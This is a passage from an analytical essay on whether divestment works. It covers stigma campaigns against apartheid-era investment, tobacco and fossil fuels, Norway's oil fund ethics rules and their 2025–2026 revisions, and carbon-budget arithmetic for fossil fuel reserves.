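4. Some of them impose a penalty, for instance by selling their shares.
5. The image of a disreputable industry crowds out whatever else people thought about it.
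6. Customers, suppliers, employees and politicians begin to treat the companies differently.

The process stops if the public does not hold the companies responsible, accepts their explanation or imposes no penalty.

In this account, the first wave of divestment, by churches and health bodies, draws attention to the issue, although the sums are tiny. Sales by prominent universities are supposed to be the tipping point, because they make it acceptable for other institutions to follow. By the last wave, large funds may exclude an industry routinely, without announcing it.

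Ansar and colleagues write that campaigners succeeded in lobbying for restrictive legislation in "almost every" campaign they reviewed. Co-author Ben Caldecott told the press that they had succeeded "in every case", according to Grist's *Divestment campaign against fossil fuels growing, says study*. The paper's own summary of nine campaigns gives weaker support. It lists American laws on South Africa and Sudan, and high taxes on alcohol and tobacco, but they note that most arms makers escaped disapproval, and they give no information on indirect effects for biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power or pornography. The first tobacco law they cite dates from 1969, more than ten years before health organisations started selling their tobacco shares.

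Stigma can also fade. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, attracted less disapproval after it expanded into food, even though it was extending its lead as the world's top cigarette seller. The combined market value of the big tobacco companies grew by nearly 15% a year between 1995 and 2013.

### Congress and South Africa

The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 is the most important precedent for the stigma argument, because it required of every American company what divesting colleges could only request. Congress had rejected an earlier version in 1972, according to *1986 Anti-Apartheid Act*, a Southern Methodist University blog page. Senate Democrats tried again in September 1985, but Republicans filibustered the bill and President Reagan issued milder sanctions. A year later Congress passed the Act and overrode Reagan's veto with the required two-thirds majority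 in each house.

Many Republicans must therefore have changed their position within about a year. Meanwhile, the number of colleges that had divested more than doubled between early 1985 and early 1987, by Knight's count. Drawing partly on opinion polls, Squires (2024) concludes in the dissertation *United States Foreign Policy Towards South Africa* that most members of Congress in both parties came to believe they had to satisfy constituents who opposed apartheid.

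Divestment campaigns probably helped create those constituents. Few Americans had reason to follow South African politics, but a fight over the college endowment or the city pension fund gave local newspapers something to report and made trustees and councillors explain themselves in public.

The timing of Johns Hopkins University's divestment, however, weakens the claim that colleges' sales of shares moved Congress. On 2 October 1986, the date on the U.S. Congress's *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986*, the university's president warned his board in a note that an alliance of faculty and students would be "non-survivable". The board adopted selective divestment less than a month later, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *The 1986 Coalition for a Free South Africa* (2023) recounts. The newspaper includes the Hopkins students among the movements that put pressure on Congress, and they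 may well deserve the credit, but the university's sale came too late to have had any influence.

The law may even have encouraged some colleges to sell. SMU's *The Anti-Apartheid Movement in North Texas* links the sharp rise in college divestment between 1984 and 1988 to the Act's passage and growing public awareness. After Congress overrode a popular president's veto to condemn apartheid, trustees no longer took much political risk by voting to divest.

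The sanctions law had other causes too. Black members of Congress had worked on the issue for years, and Charles Diggs of Michigan had used his chairmanship of a House subcommittee on Africa to draw attention to it, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. South Africa was also in revolt, and Americans could watch the police response on the evening news. The same pictures could have moved students to occupy an office, trustees to sell and senators to vote for sanctions. In that case, divestment and support for sanctions would have grown together without either causing the other.

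One way to separate these explanations would be to compare members of Congress whose home cities and colleges had divested with similar members whose had not. If local divestment mattered, the first group should have been more likely to change their votes between 1985 and 1986. The comparison would not be conclusive, because places that divested early probably disliked apartheid more to begin with.

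It is also unclear how much the Act achieved. In a 2014 lecture, the economist Ivo Welch said that the Johannesburg stock exchange showed no statistically significant change despite the Act, and that even a worldwide embargo "seemed to have zero effect economically" (Liu, 2014, *Professor gives lecture on limited fiscal impact of divestment*). A student campaigner in the audience replied that divestment is a political tool for taking a moral stance and putting pressure on people in power. That is a good reply to someone who looks only at share prices before a law passes, but it is less convincing once the law has passed and its economic effects are in doubt. Sanctions can, however, also weaken a government by isolating it diplomatically.

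### Philip Morris's private worries

A company that fears stigma is unlikely to say so openly, but lawsuits against the tobacco industry made many of its internal documents public. Nathaniel Wander and Ruth Malone, of the University of California, San Francisco, used them to study how Philip Morris resisted divestment.

The company made similar arguments against divestment at Johns Hopkins and Yale, and stressed its financial contributions, according to a UCSF news release (2004). Malone described tobacco shares and tobacco research grants as "two sides of the same coin", since the industry funded research partly to gain legitimacy. A medical school that sold its shares but took the grants would still be helping the industry's reputation.

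The fight then moved to public pension funds. After states began suing tobacco companies in 1994 for the cost of treating smokers, campaigners pointed out that one part of a state government was suing the companies while another was trying to reduce smoking and a third was investing in cigarettes. Wander and Malone (2006), in *Fiscal versus social responsibility*, found that Philip Morris led the opposition to divestment and consistently presented the issue as one of financial policy. The company insisted that funds had to serve only their beneficiaries, not the general public, and put high returns first.

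*Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco* (Wander and Malone, 2007) explains that campaigners had asked whether states should pay their bills with profits from addiction, and whether they gained anything from income that came with higher healthcare costs. Philip Morris preferred to discuss only whether tobacco was a good investment, a sensible strategy for a company that would lose an argument about health. But falling tobacco share prices, for which the industry was as much to blame as its critics, made this strategy harder. According to the paper, the company commissioned a report from Wilshire Associates, an influential investment adviser, to try to regain the confidence of public fund managers.

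Only seven states divested from tobacco, though campaigners drew attention to the issue in at least 18 others. Wander and Malone still think the campaign helped to separate the industry from important allies. *The tobacco industry in Australian society*, from Tobacco in Australia, reports that research on industry documents also shows the industry worried that divestment would add to its stigma.

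The documents are better evidence than a coincidence of dates because they record what Philip Morris expected, and the company had no reason to exaggerate its opponents' influence in private. But a company may guard against a small risk if doing so is cheap, and Philip Morris spent very little on a few letters and a consultant's report. Its managers could also have been wrong about the danger.

Other events in the same years did much more obvious damage to the tobacco industry's reputation. In 1994 the head of the US Food and Drug Administration told Congress that nicotine was highly addictive, and documents released in lawsuits revealed how companies had hidden evidence that smoking was harmful. By 2000, Philip Morris's own research found that it was among the least trusted companies in America, according to *‘Public enemy no. 1’*, an article about tobacco money for AIDS organisations. By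 then the company had begun an image campaign that advertised its donations to the arts and to work on homelessness and domestic abuse, as *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* describes.

Ansar and colleagues say that several pension funds sold their tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the FDA's push for regulation had made the companies' future profits uncertain. In their model, selling publicly makes restrictive laws more likely, but here the prospect of restrictions led investors to sell.

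### McKibben and the climate debate

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman of the University of Michigan looked for a change in what people talk about, an earlier step in the process. They used software to analyse some 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015, starting shortly before Bill McKibben's Rolling Stone article and ending after the divestment campaign had spread across the country.

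Schifeling and Hoffman were testing for a *radical flank effect*, the effect that radicals have on moderates who share their cause. It can be positive, as when Malcolm X made Martin Luther King Jr. seem moderate to white Americans who had thought him extreme, or negative, if the public judges every environmental group by the few people who drive spikes into trees to stop loggers. Both examples come from their article in The Conversation, *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*.

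*The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) describes the three steps of Schifeling and Hoffman's analysis. They first traced mentions of McKibben, his group 350.org and divestment. They then looked at whether the demand for divestment had entered mainstream discussion separately from the people who made it. Finally, they mapped the connections between issues to see which were central to the debate and which were peripheral.

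Until mid-2012, liberal issues such as carbon taxes and conservative ones such as denying climate change were about equally central to the debate, and divestment was marginal. Over the following year, divestment and the liberal issues rose together to dominate it. Both slumped between late 2014 and mid-2015 but stayed more prominent than before until the end of the period.

The language of the debate also changed. McKibben had called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One". The business press expressed the same idea in the terms "stranded assets" and "unburnable carbon", meaning reserves that companies may never be able to sell, and the governor of the Bank of England was soon discussing the risk. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change, had much less effect on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that financiers could translate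 McKibben's message into their own terms but could not do the same with Klein's.

The change in the debate is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in October 2012, just as divestment was becoming news, and could by itself have pushed the press towards carbon taxes. Some of the rise in attention may also have been a recovery from a low point. Hoffman said that before the campaign "few journalists were writing about issues such as stranded assets or cap-and-trade", according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. But in 2009 the House of Representatives had passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill failed in the Senate, so 2011, when the comparison starts, was probably a low point for the subject.

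Roberts adds that the study covers only the United States, where one of the two main parties rejected climate policy outright, and that it ends before the 2016 election. Newspapers published more articles about carbon taxes, but the United States still has no national carbon tax.

### The sale or the campaign?

Defenders of divestment can argue that it is more persuasive than most protest because, unlike a petition that anyone can sign, it requires a cautious institution to act. When a university with a reputation to protect gives up an investment and explains why, people who distrust activists may take the complaint seriously for the first time.

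But cautious institutions usually wait until it is safe to act. Harvard divested from tobacco only after decades of medical evidence, and the Johns Hopkins board acted on South Africa when its president feared a revolt on campus. The universities with the most influence tend to sell after the public is already convinced, so their sales may reflect public opinion more than they change it.

Much of the effect may come from the campaign, whether or not anyone sells. Swarthmore refused to divest from fossil fuels, yet the sit-in there made the news and students elsewhere copied the demand. A college can therefore help to stigmatise an industry without meaning to, by arguing publicly about it. This is encouraging for campaigners, but it weakens their case to a board of trustees, who are deciding whether to sell, not whether students should protest.

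### Laws against divesting

Stigma can also provoke a backlash from an industry's supporters. In 2021 Texas legislators passed Senate Bill 13 to discourage divestment from oil and gas, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas law barring state investment in firms boycotting fossil fuels declared unconstitutional* (2026). It was one of several measures in Republican states against investors who consider environmental or social issues. Texas holds more than 40% of the nation's proven crude oil reserves (ESG Today, *Texas Judge Strikes Down Law Blacklisting Investment Firms*), and many people there see oil companies as employers.

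The Texas law used the campaigners' own tactic, divestment, against financial companies that boycotted energy companies. It required the state's comptroller, its chief financial officer, to list these companies. Certain state funds then had to sell their holdings in the listed companies, unless selling would probably lose them money (Fenwick, *Strike Two for Texas*, 2026). The listed companies also could not compete for state contracts.

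Texas's anti-ESG law treated a company as boycotting fossil fuel companies if it refused to deal with them, or took other action meant to penalise them, without "an ordinary business purpose", according to *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG ‘Boycott’ Law*, by Duckworth, Huber and Pierce. A bank that stopped lending to a coal mine because it expected to lose money had a defence, but a much weaker one if it also announced that coal was wrecking the climate. The law therefore penalised the public condemnation that the stigma argument depends on, and gave banks a reason to describe moral decisions as financial ones.

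On 4 February 2026, federal judge Alan Albright declared the law unconstitutional and barred Texas from enforcing it, as Duckworth and colleagues report. He held that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising companies for "all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels", and that it was too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment. The American Sustainable Business Council had brought the case in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas’ Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge* (2026). According to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Anti-ESG Law Blocked by Federal Judge*, the order is permanent unless a higher court reverses it.

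The ruling does not strike down similar laws in other states, such as those Kentucky and West Virginia passed in 2022, though opponents of those laws can cite it. It also did not concern a separate 2021 Texas law that denies many government contracts to companies that discriminate against the firearms industry. Texas could also try to pass a new law with a narrower definition of a boycott. A bank that wants business from several of these states therefore still has reason not to say why it won't finance a coal mine.

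## Weapons exclusions and the Norwegian oil fund's test of future risk

Many investors who hold shares in ordinary arms makers refuse to hold a company that makes cluster munitions, even if it sells them only to democracies with careful armies. Since 2004, Norway's state pension fund, which invests the country's oil revenue abroad, has had a rule against holding such companies and another against holding companies that are likely to contribute to serious wrongs in future. The second rule is probably the closest thing in ordinary investment practice to a test for harm that has not happened yet.

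### Products that no customer makes acceptable

Whether it is wrong to sell a rifle depends largely on the buyer, since a police force and a death squad will use it differently. A rifle maker can therefore answer its critics by choosing its customers. A maker of cluster munitions can't do this so easily, because even when an army uses the weapon as designed, some bomblets fail to explode on landing and kill farmers and children years later, regardless of who dropped them or why.

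The Norwegian government's (2004) guidelines for the oil fund express this idea by excluding producers of weapons "whose normal use violates fundamental humanitarian principles". Cluster bombs fit this description even though an army could drop them on an empty desert and clear up afterwards, because armies do not normally use them that way.

A manufacturer might reply that its own bomblets almost always explode or disarm themselves. Few pension funds could check this, but they can rely on the definitions in the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which diplomats and soldiers have already debated. Both treaties ban production as well as use. The 2008 treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, each able to find a single target and disarm itself. Investors can also apply these definitions to companies in countries that never joined the treaties, such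 as the United States and Singapore.

Treaties give investors less support for excluding nuclear arms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits them to negotiate on disarmament, but lets them keep their weapons in the meantime. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Investors who exclude nuclear weapons makers therefore need their own moral argument. Norway's fund relied on the normal-use rule and has listed nuclear weapons alongside chemical and biological ones.

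It is also hard to decide which companies count as makers of nuclear weapons. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, a nuclear weapon needs hundreds of specially made components, and excluding every supplier would be very difficult in practice. The Council, which advises the fund, hired a nuclear weapons expert in 2017 to help it decide which components were essential. It did not count submarines built to carry nuclear missiles until the guidelines were revised in 2021.

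Two well-known producers have given up cluster munitions. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold them. The American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making its air-dropped cluster weapon, and blamed weak orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. Textron's explanation gives little support to the leverage argument, because it concerns customers and politicians rather than the cost of capital. It fits the stigma argument better, though weak orders alone might have been enough, and a company has little reason to credit its critics. Both companies had plenty of other products, which made it easier to drop this one.

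### The robber's accomplice and the robber's children

The Norwegian rules go back to a committee chaired by Professor Hans Petter Graver, which reported in June 2003, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007). The Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund* preserves the committee's reasoning in English.

Norwegians disagree about ethics, and many people who will depend on the fund are not yet born and cannot choose its managers. The committee therefore looked for principles that people with different outlooks could all accept. It concluded that the fund owes future Norwegians a good return and owes people in every country respect for their basic rights.

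An investor might sell shares to influence a company, to punish it or to avoid complicity in what it does. The committee based exclusion on avoiding complicity. It thought punishment was not the fund's job, and it expected only modest influence because the fund then owned less than half a percent of the markets it invested in and could own at most 3% of any company.

The Graver committee did not rely on the benefit argument because it held that profiting from a wrong is not enough to make someone complicit. A bank robber's children are not accomplices even if the loot pays for their upbringing, and neither is a man who sells more burglar alarms when burglaries rise. By contrast, the committee argued that a person who holds the door open for the robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could easily have got out without help.

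Yet the committee thought that shareholders can be complicit partly because they invest in order to profit from the company. Its other reasons were that owning shares creates a lasting connection and that investors are free to choose. Choice seems to matter most here, because the robber's children could not have chosen a different father. Kutz would still object that owning shares is not a way of taking part, and the committee wrote only that ownership in such cases "may be regarded as complicity".

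The test therefore concerns future conduct, because selling shares can prevent an investor's complicity in what a company does next but cannot undo complicity in what it has already done. The fund can keep a mining company that poisoned a river but has since closed the mine and cleaned up, while it may have to sell its shares in one that is about to clear a forest. Past misconduct matters as evidence of what a company is likely to do. The committee also said that investors are not complicit in acts that nobody could have anticipated or that the company could not have controlled.

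### What makes a risk unacceptable

The 2004 guidelines divided exclusions into two kinds. The product criteria, as they are now called, excluded any company that made a listed weapon, and later any that made tobacco or recreational cannabis. The conduct criteria allowed the fund to exclude a company if there was an unacceptable risk that the company would contribute to gross human rights violations, abuses in war, severe environmental damage, gross corruption or other particularly serious breaches of ethical norms.

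The Council on Ethics, a five-member body with its own staff, investigated companies and made recommendations. The finance ministry ruled on these recommendations at first. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, later took over that role.

None of these bodies appears to have put a figure on "unacceptable". The later Mestad committee reviewed the rules in the Norwegian government's *Values and Responsibility* (2020). According to the Council on Ethics, the committee wanted a high threshold and told the Council to weigh how serious a violation is against how closely the company is involved. A company is closely involved if it causes, facilitates or encourages a violation by a business partner. A looser connection can be enough if the violation is particularly serious and foreseeable. Critics of AI companies would need seriousness to make up for a low probability too, and it is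 less clear that it can.

The Council needs reliable and verifiable information, but often can't get it. For example, security concerns prevent it from commissioning on-site inspections of working conditions in the Gulf States, so it relies on press reports and credible campaign groups. The Mestad committee said that in special situations, where the risk of gross violations is high enough, a lack of information can help make the risk unacceptable, especially if the company is unwilling to cooperate. It also said the Council must judge companies individually and never recommend excluding a whole sector.

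The Council on Ethics has sometimes acted before the worst harm occurred. One case in 2025 concerned mining in an Indonesian rainforest where an Indigenous group lives in isolation. According to the Council's *Annual Report 2025*, clearing the forest would reduce the group's territory and food supply, and contact with outsiders could bring diseases to which its members have no immunity. The Council judged that this could endanger the group's existence and recommended exclusion. It did so without waiting for deaths, but the causes of harm were well understood because the effects of miners' arrival on isolated groups were already known.

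### The bulldozers

The Council's most controversial recommendation of 2025 concerned Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. The company delivered bulldozers to the US authorities. The bulldozers were then modified for military use, and Israeli authorities used them to destroy Palestinian property.

The Council first had to identify a serious violation. It found that the destruction was widespread and illegal, which brought the case under the criterion on people's rights in war or conflict.

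The Council then had to decide whether Caterpillar contributed. The company demolished no homes itself, and the modifications came after it had made the machines. It could also cite the Graver committee's point about matters outside a company's control. But the guidelines use "contribution" in its ordinary sense, which does not require legal guilt. In war cases, the Council considers how important a product is to the violation, whether the company supplies it regularly and whether anyone has specially adapted it. Bulldozers are plainly important to demolishing houses, and Caterpillar could decide whether to keep supplying them even though it could not control the Israeli army.

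The connection also had to be continuing, since past demolitions alone would not have justified exclusion. This requirement protected other companies. The Council investigated sales of weapons used in Gaza in 2024 and 2025 and recommended no exclusions under the arms-sales criterion, mainly because the deliveries had ended or the equipment was not of a kind that the criterion covered. (The fund had already excluded several of Israel's suppliers on other grounds.)

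Before recommending exclusion for conduct, the Council sends the company a draft for comment. Norges Bank then has to consider whether using its rights as a shareholder would work better than exclusion. It chose to sell its shares in Caterpillar in the summer of 2025.

Reasonable people could accept all these facts and still disagree about the second step, because the user got a general-purpose machine through a government. Cloud computing and AI models raise the same difficulty.

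### Coal, climate and autonomous weapons

In 2016 the fund added two rules on climate change. A product criterion let Norges Bank exclude mining and power companies that depended on thermal coal for more than 30% of their business. From 2019 the bank could also exclude very large coal producers and users, regardless of coal's share of their business. A conduct criterion covered companies whose acts or omissions lead to "unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions". This stretched the idea of contribution, because no single company's emissions cause an identifiable flood or death. By the end of 2025 the bank had excluded 65 companies for coal, more than for any other reason, without the Council's involvement.

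The list does not include autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The 2021 revision, which mostly followed the Mestad committee's report, did not add them, though it did add a criterion on arms sales to states that seriously and systematically break the laws of war. The rule could still cover autonomous weapons, since the listed weapons are only examples of those whose normal use violates humanitarian principles. But whether an autonomous weapon's normal use does so depends on how well it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which engineers may improve, whereas a landmine will never be able to do this. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so investors have no agreed definition to use.

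### Ten years of decisions

Between 2015 and 2025, the Council on Ethics assessed over 1,000 cases. Following its recommendations, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies, 13 of them because the rules had changed, and placed 23 under observation, usually for four years. The Council had wanted to exclude seven of those 23. The bank chose to hold talks with another ten companies, which the Council was not allowed to recommend.

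The threshold was high in practice. Of 261 new cases in 2025, the Council recommended exclusion in eight and closed 174 without making a recommendation or passing information to the bank. ForUM, a Norwegian civil society network, thought the threshold was too high. In a letter to the governing Labour Party, *Helhetlig gjennomgang og styrking av det etiske rammeverket for SPU* (2025), it complained that the system took too little account of risk and was poorly suited to wars.

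Over the decade, the bank readmitted 20 companies once the grounds for excluding them had gone. Exclusion may not have caused these changes, because a company may sell a mine or drop a product for other reasons. The evidence that scrutiny short of exclusion had an effect is somewhat stronger. Two partners of a state-owned telecoms company in Myanmar have been under observation since 2023 because of the risk of government surveillance. After talks with the Council and campaign groups, they separated their organisation and finances from the state-owned company and began regular human rights checks.

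### The suspension of November 2025

The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the fund's decision to exclude Caterpillar, which seemed to rest on illegitimate claims, according to Valori's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi*. Critics in Norway, meanwhile, attacked the fund for still owning companies linked to the war in Gaza.

On 4 November 2025 Parliament told the government to review the ethical rules and suspend new exclusions. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said he wanted to avoid having to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, which cites the Financial Times. The fund mostly tracks a global share index and has over half its money in the United States. Without the largest technology companies, it would hardly be a global index fund and would have a worse balance of risk and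 return, according to the review committee's mandate in the Norwegian government's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025).

The conduct criteria allowed exclusion without requiring it, so the worry about forced sales was overstated. Norges Bank could have kept the shares and talked to the companies. But if the Council had publicly recommended selling the shares, the bank would have had to defend keeping them to critics at home.

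Stoltenberg's other reason, which is harder to dismiss, was that the boundary between military and civilian technology had blurred. He said in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) that this made it "increasingly difficult to draw a clear line" around contribution. A company that sells software to much of the world will have some customers who use it to do terrible things. If each such use counted as contribution, the fund could own very few large technology companies.

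Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the Council still investigates companies by the same criteria, but it only passes information to the bank and does not publish it. The bank can talk to companies, vote, or sell shares within its investment mandate. For now, it can readmit excluded companies but cannot exclude new ones. The list of exclusions contained 180 companies at the end of 2025.

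### The proposals of October 2026

On 15 October 2026, a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, recommended in its report, NOU 2026: 11, that Norges Bank normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails. The Council would still assess risks but no longer recommend what to do about them, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one of the committee's members teaches.

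The committee also wants to let the fund invest in nuclear-weapons makers based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, namely the United States, Britain and France. These companies include Lockheed Martin, Boeing and BAE Systems. The committee argues that the security situation has worsened, NATO's nuclear deterrent has become more important, and these companies make weapons Norway needs. Stoltenberg called it "a paradox" that the fund can't invest in companies that make the deterrent credible.

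Norway relies on nuclear weapons, and its membership of NATO probably implicates it in them more than a small shareholding would. But people can depend on something and still decline to profit from it. The proposal also changes the kind of rule this is, because the normal-use rule applied to a weapon whoever held it, and an American warhead would kill civilians as indiscriminately as a Russian one. Treating deterrence as the normal use of a nuclear weapon would allow investment in Russia's suppliers too. Limiting the exception to allies makes sense as security policy, but it is hard to derive from a judgement about the weapon.

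Critics mostly attacked the nuclear proposal. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, said the world needed disarmament, and the head of Labour's own youth organisation objected to making money at the risk of wiping out humanity (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). The Norwegian Red Cross said that investing in nuclear weapons signals to the world that they are acceptable (*Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari*, Blueconomy). The right-wing Progress Party welcomed the change, saying the fund should secure Norwegians' welfare and not serve as a tool of foreign policy.

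The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, a former chief executive of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, was more concerned about the Council's loss of power. He argued that the old system had made decisions consistent, predictable and open, which kept politics out of them, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The committee, by contrast, thinks the fund had strayed into foreign policy and should leave other states' conduct to Norway's diplomats, according to UA.News' *Norwegian committee urges fund to invest in nuclear weapons makers*, citing Al Jazeera.

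Brandtzæg seems right about the procedure. Unlike the bank, the Council doesn't have to worry about returns, and a published recommendation lets outsiders see when the bank has declined to follow it. The committee wants the bank to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why. But some assessments could become confidential, so if the Council warned about a company and the bank chose private talks, the public might never find out. Under the old system, the Council could not recommend talks even where they were the best option. Letting it do so would have fixed that flaw without taking away its power to make recommendations.

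The government has not yet decided. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said it would form an opinion after a public consultation that ends on 15 January 2027, and it plans to put a proposal to Parliament in the spring. Labour governs as a minority and relies on the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget. Both parties oppose the nuclear change, but Labour passed the 2025 suspension with votes from the right and could do so again. On 28 October Brandtzæg said he would stay until the final decision and resign if the government adopted the proposals.

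## Fossil fuels: the argument from future harm and incompatible business models

The Norwegian fund's conduct rule depends on what a company is likely to do next, which outsiders usually have to guess. Oil, gas and coal companies make this easier by publishing their reserves, the fuel they have found and expect to extract at a profit. In his case for divestment, McKibben compared these reserves with a limit on emissions.

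### From a limit on warming to a wrong plan

The argument has five steps:

1. Keeping warming below a given level limits how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit.
2. Burning the reserves that companies and governments already own would emit far more than that.
3. The companies' share prices and spending plans assume that they will sell these reserves and find more.
4. So their business plans can succeed only if the world breaks the limit.
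5. Breaking the limit would do grave harm, and investors should not finance or profit from a plan that depends on it.

The first step relies on the fact that warming rises nearly in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. It hardly matters whether a tonne is emitted this year or in 2040. A maximum temperature therefore implies a maximum total, and the part not yet emitted is the *carbon budget*.

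The third step is plausible because fossil fuels have few uses besides burning. The philosopher Alex Lenferna (2019), in *Equitably Ending the Fossil Fuel Era*, reports that people burn over 90% of them, so reserves that nobody may burn would lose most of their value.

The fourth step is harder to defend, because what is true of the industry may not be true of any one company. Suppose the carbon budget has room for 100 tonnes and ten companies own 40 tonnes each. Any one of them could burn all it owns without exceeding the budget, and each can say that the others will have to stop.

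Campaigners therefore need evidence about the particular company. Lenferna cites a 2017 analysis which found that Shell and BP were basing their plans on 5°C of warming by 2100, although both supported the Paris Agreement, in which governments had promised to keep warming well below 2°C. The analysis doesn't show what either company plans today. A company could reply that it was only predicting what governments would do, but if it drills because it expects them to fail, it makes their failure a little more likely.

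A company's spending on new fields is better evidence that its business model is incompatible with limiting warming to 2°C. Lenferna also cites a 2016 calculation by Oil Change International, a campaign group, that the wells and mines already operating held enough carbon to take the world past that limit. If that is right, a company can open a new field within the limit only if somebody else closes an old one early.

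### McKibben's arithmetic, then and now

Bill Hare of Greenpeace compared fossil fuel reserves with a carbon budget in 1997, before McKibben did. He found that known reserves would release twice what a 2°C limit allowed, as Lenferna recounts. In 2011 the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a London think tank, coined the term *carbon bubble* for the money that investors stood to lose if governments enforced the limit. McKibben's article took the idea from financial analysts to the public a year later.

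McKibben's figure for reserves, 2,795 billion tonnes, was almost five times his budget of 565 billion, so about four fifths of the reserves would have to stay in the ground.

The world has emitted more than 40 billion tonnes a year since 2012, enough to use up McKibben's budget of 565 billion. Yet Forster and colleagues put the budget at the start of 2026 at 690 billion tonnes for an 83% chance of staying below 2°C, which is larger than McKibben's figure for an 80% chance. The two estimates come from different methods, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the remaining budget has grown. It does show that scientific estimates of a carbon budget can change by hundreds of billions of tonnes. Changes in other pollutants, such as methane, could also raise or lower the estimate by about 200 billion tonnes.

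The budget for 1.5°C, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious goal, is much smaller. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

The reserves figure is out of date too. Since 2012 the world has burned enough fossil fuel to emit roughly 500 billion tonnes of CO2, so reserves holding about 2,300 billion tonnes would remain if nobody had found any more. The table compares both reserves figures with the old and new budgets, in billions of tonnes of CO2.

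| Limit on warming | Budget | If reserves are 2,795 | If reserves are 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C, 80% chance (McKibben, 2012) | 565 | 4.9 times the budget | |
| 2°C, 83% chance (2026) | 690 | 4.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 2°C, even chance (2026) | 1,050 | 2.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.5°C (2026) | 150 | 19 times | 15 times |

The second step of the argument therefore still holds with the new numbers, but the share of reserves that must stay in the ground depends heavily on how much risk people will accept. If people accept an even chance of staying below 2°C, companies could burn more than a third of the 2,795 billion tonnes rather than a fifth.

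In September 2026 the United Nations declared that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). Emissions beyond that point will still do harm, because another 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds roughly 0.045°C whether or not the world has already missed a target. Burning the whole 2,795 billion tonnes would add about 1.3°C to the 1.37°C of warming that people had caused by 2025. An oil company therefore can't use the missed target to dismiss the harm from its plans, although the miss does make it harder to say which plans are acceptable.

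### A wrong plan and a bad investment

Campaigners often combine a moral claim, that a plan to burn fossil fuel reserves is wrong, with a financial one, that the reserves will lose value and investors should sell before that happens. *The Responsible Investor's Guide to Climate Change* (Sachs and Sachs, 2015) gives both as reasons to divest, and *Investing in Climate Failure* (Lenferna, 2015) argues that divestment helps institutions make better ethical and financial decisions.

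But one of the two claims can be true without the other. Suppose an oil share will be worth $100 if governments let companies burn their reserves and $40 if they enforce the limit. If investors think there is a 20% chance of enforcement, the share trades at $88. An investor who puts the chance at 50% thinks the share is worth $70 and should sell. An investor who agrees with the market has no financial reason to sell, however immoral she thinks the plan is.

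Her moral reason, by contrast, gets stronger as governments become less likely to enforce the limit, because the company is then more likely to carry out its plan and she should expect more harm. If governments do enforce it, the shareholders lose money but the worst climate damage is avoided. Both the financial loss and the climate damage are real risks in advance, but a company can't burn all its reserves and also have most of them stranded in the ground.

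The financial claim can also be true of a company that has done nothing wrong, since cheap electric cars would hurt a scrupulous oil company as much as a reckless one. The moral claim can be true of a very profitable company, as it may have been of tobacco companies for decades.

Lenferna concluded in 2015 that much of the industry is overvalued if the world keeps warming below 2°C. That condition looks doubtful. According to UN figures in ZDFheute's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Governments' plans would cut them by 15% at most, even if every country carried them out in full. An investor who sells because she expects strict laws soon may be wrong, though solar panels could make some reserves unprofitable to extract even without new laws.

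Trustees may find the financial argument easier to accept because it doesn't require them to judge anyone. But it doesn't justify a lasting exclusion, so a college that wants one needs the moral claim. If the share in the example fell to $60, the investor who thought it was worth $70 should buy it back. She would also have sold it to somebody who, by her own estimate, paid too much.

### Is the harm unnecessary?

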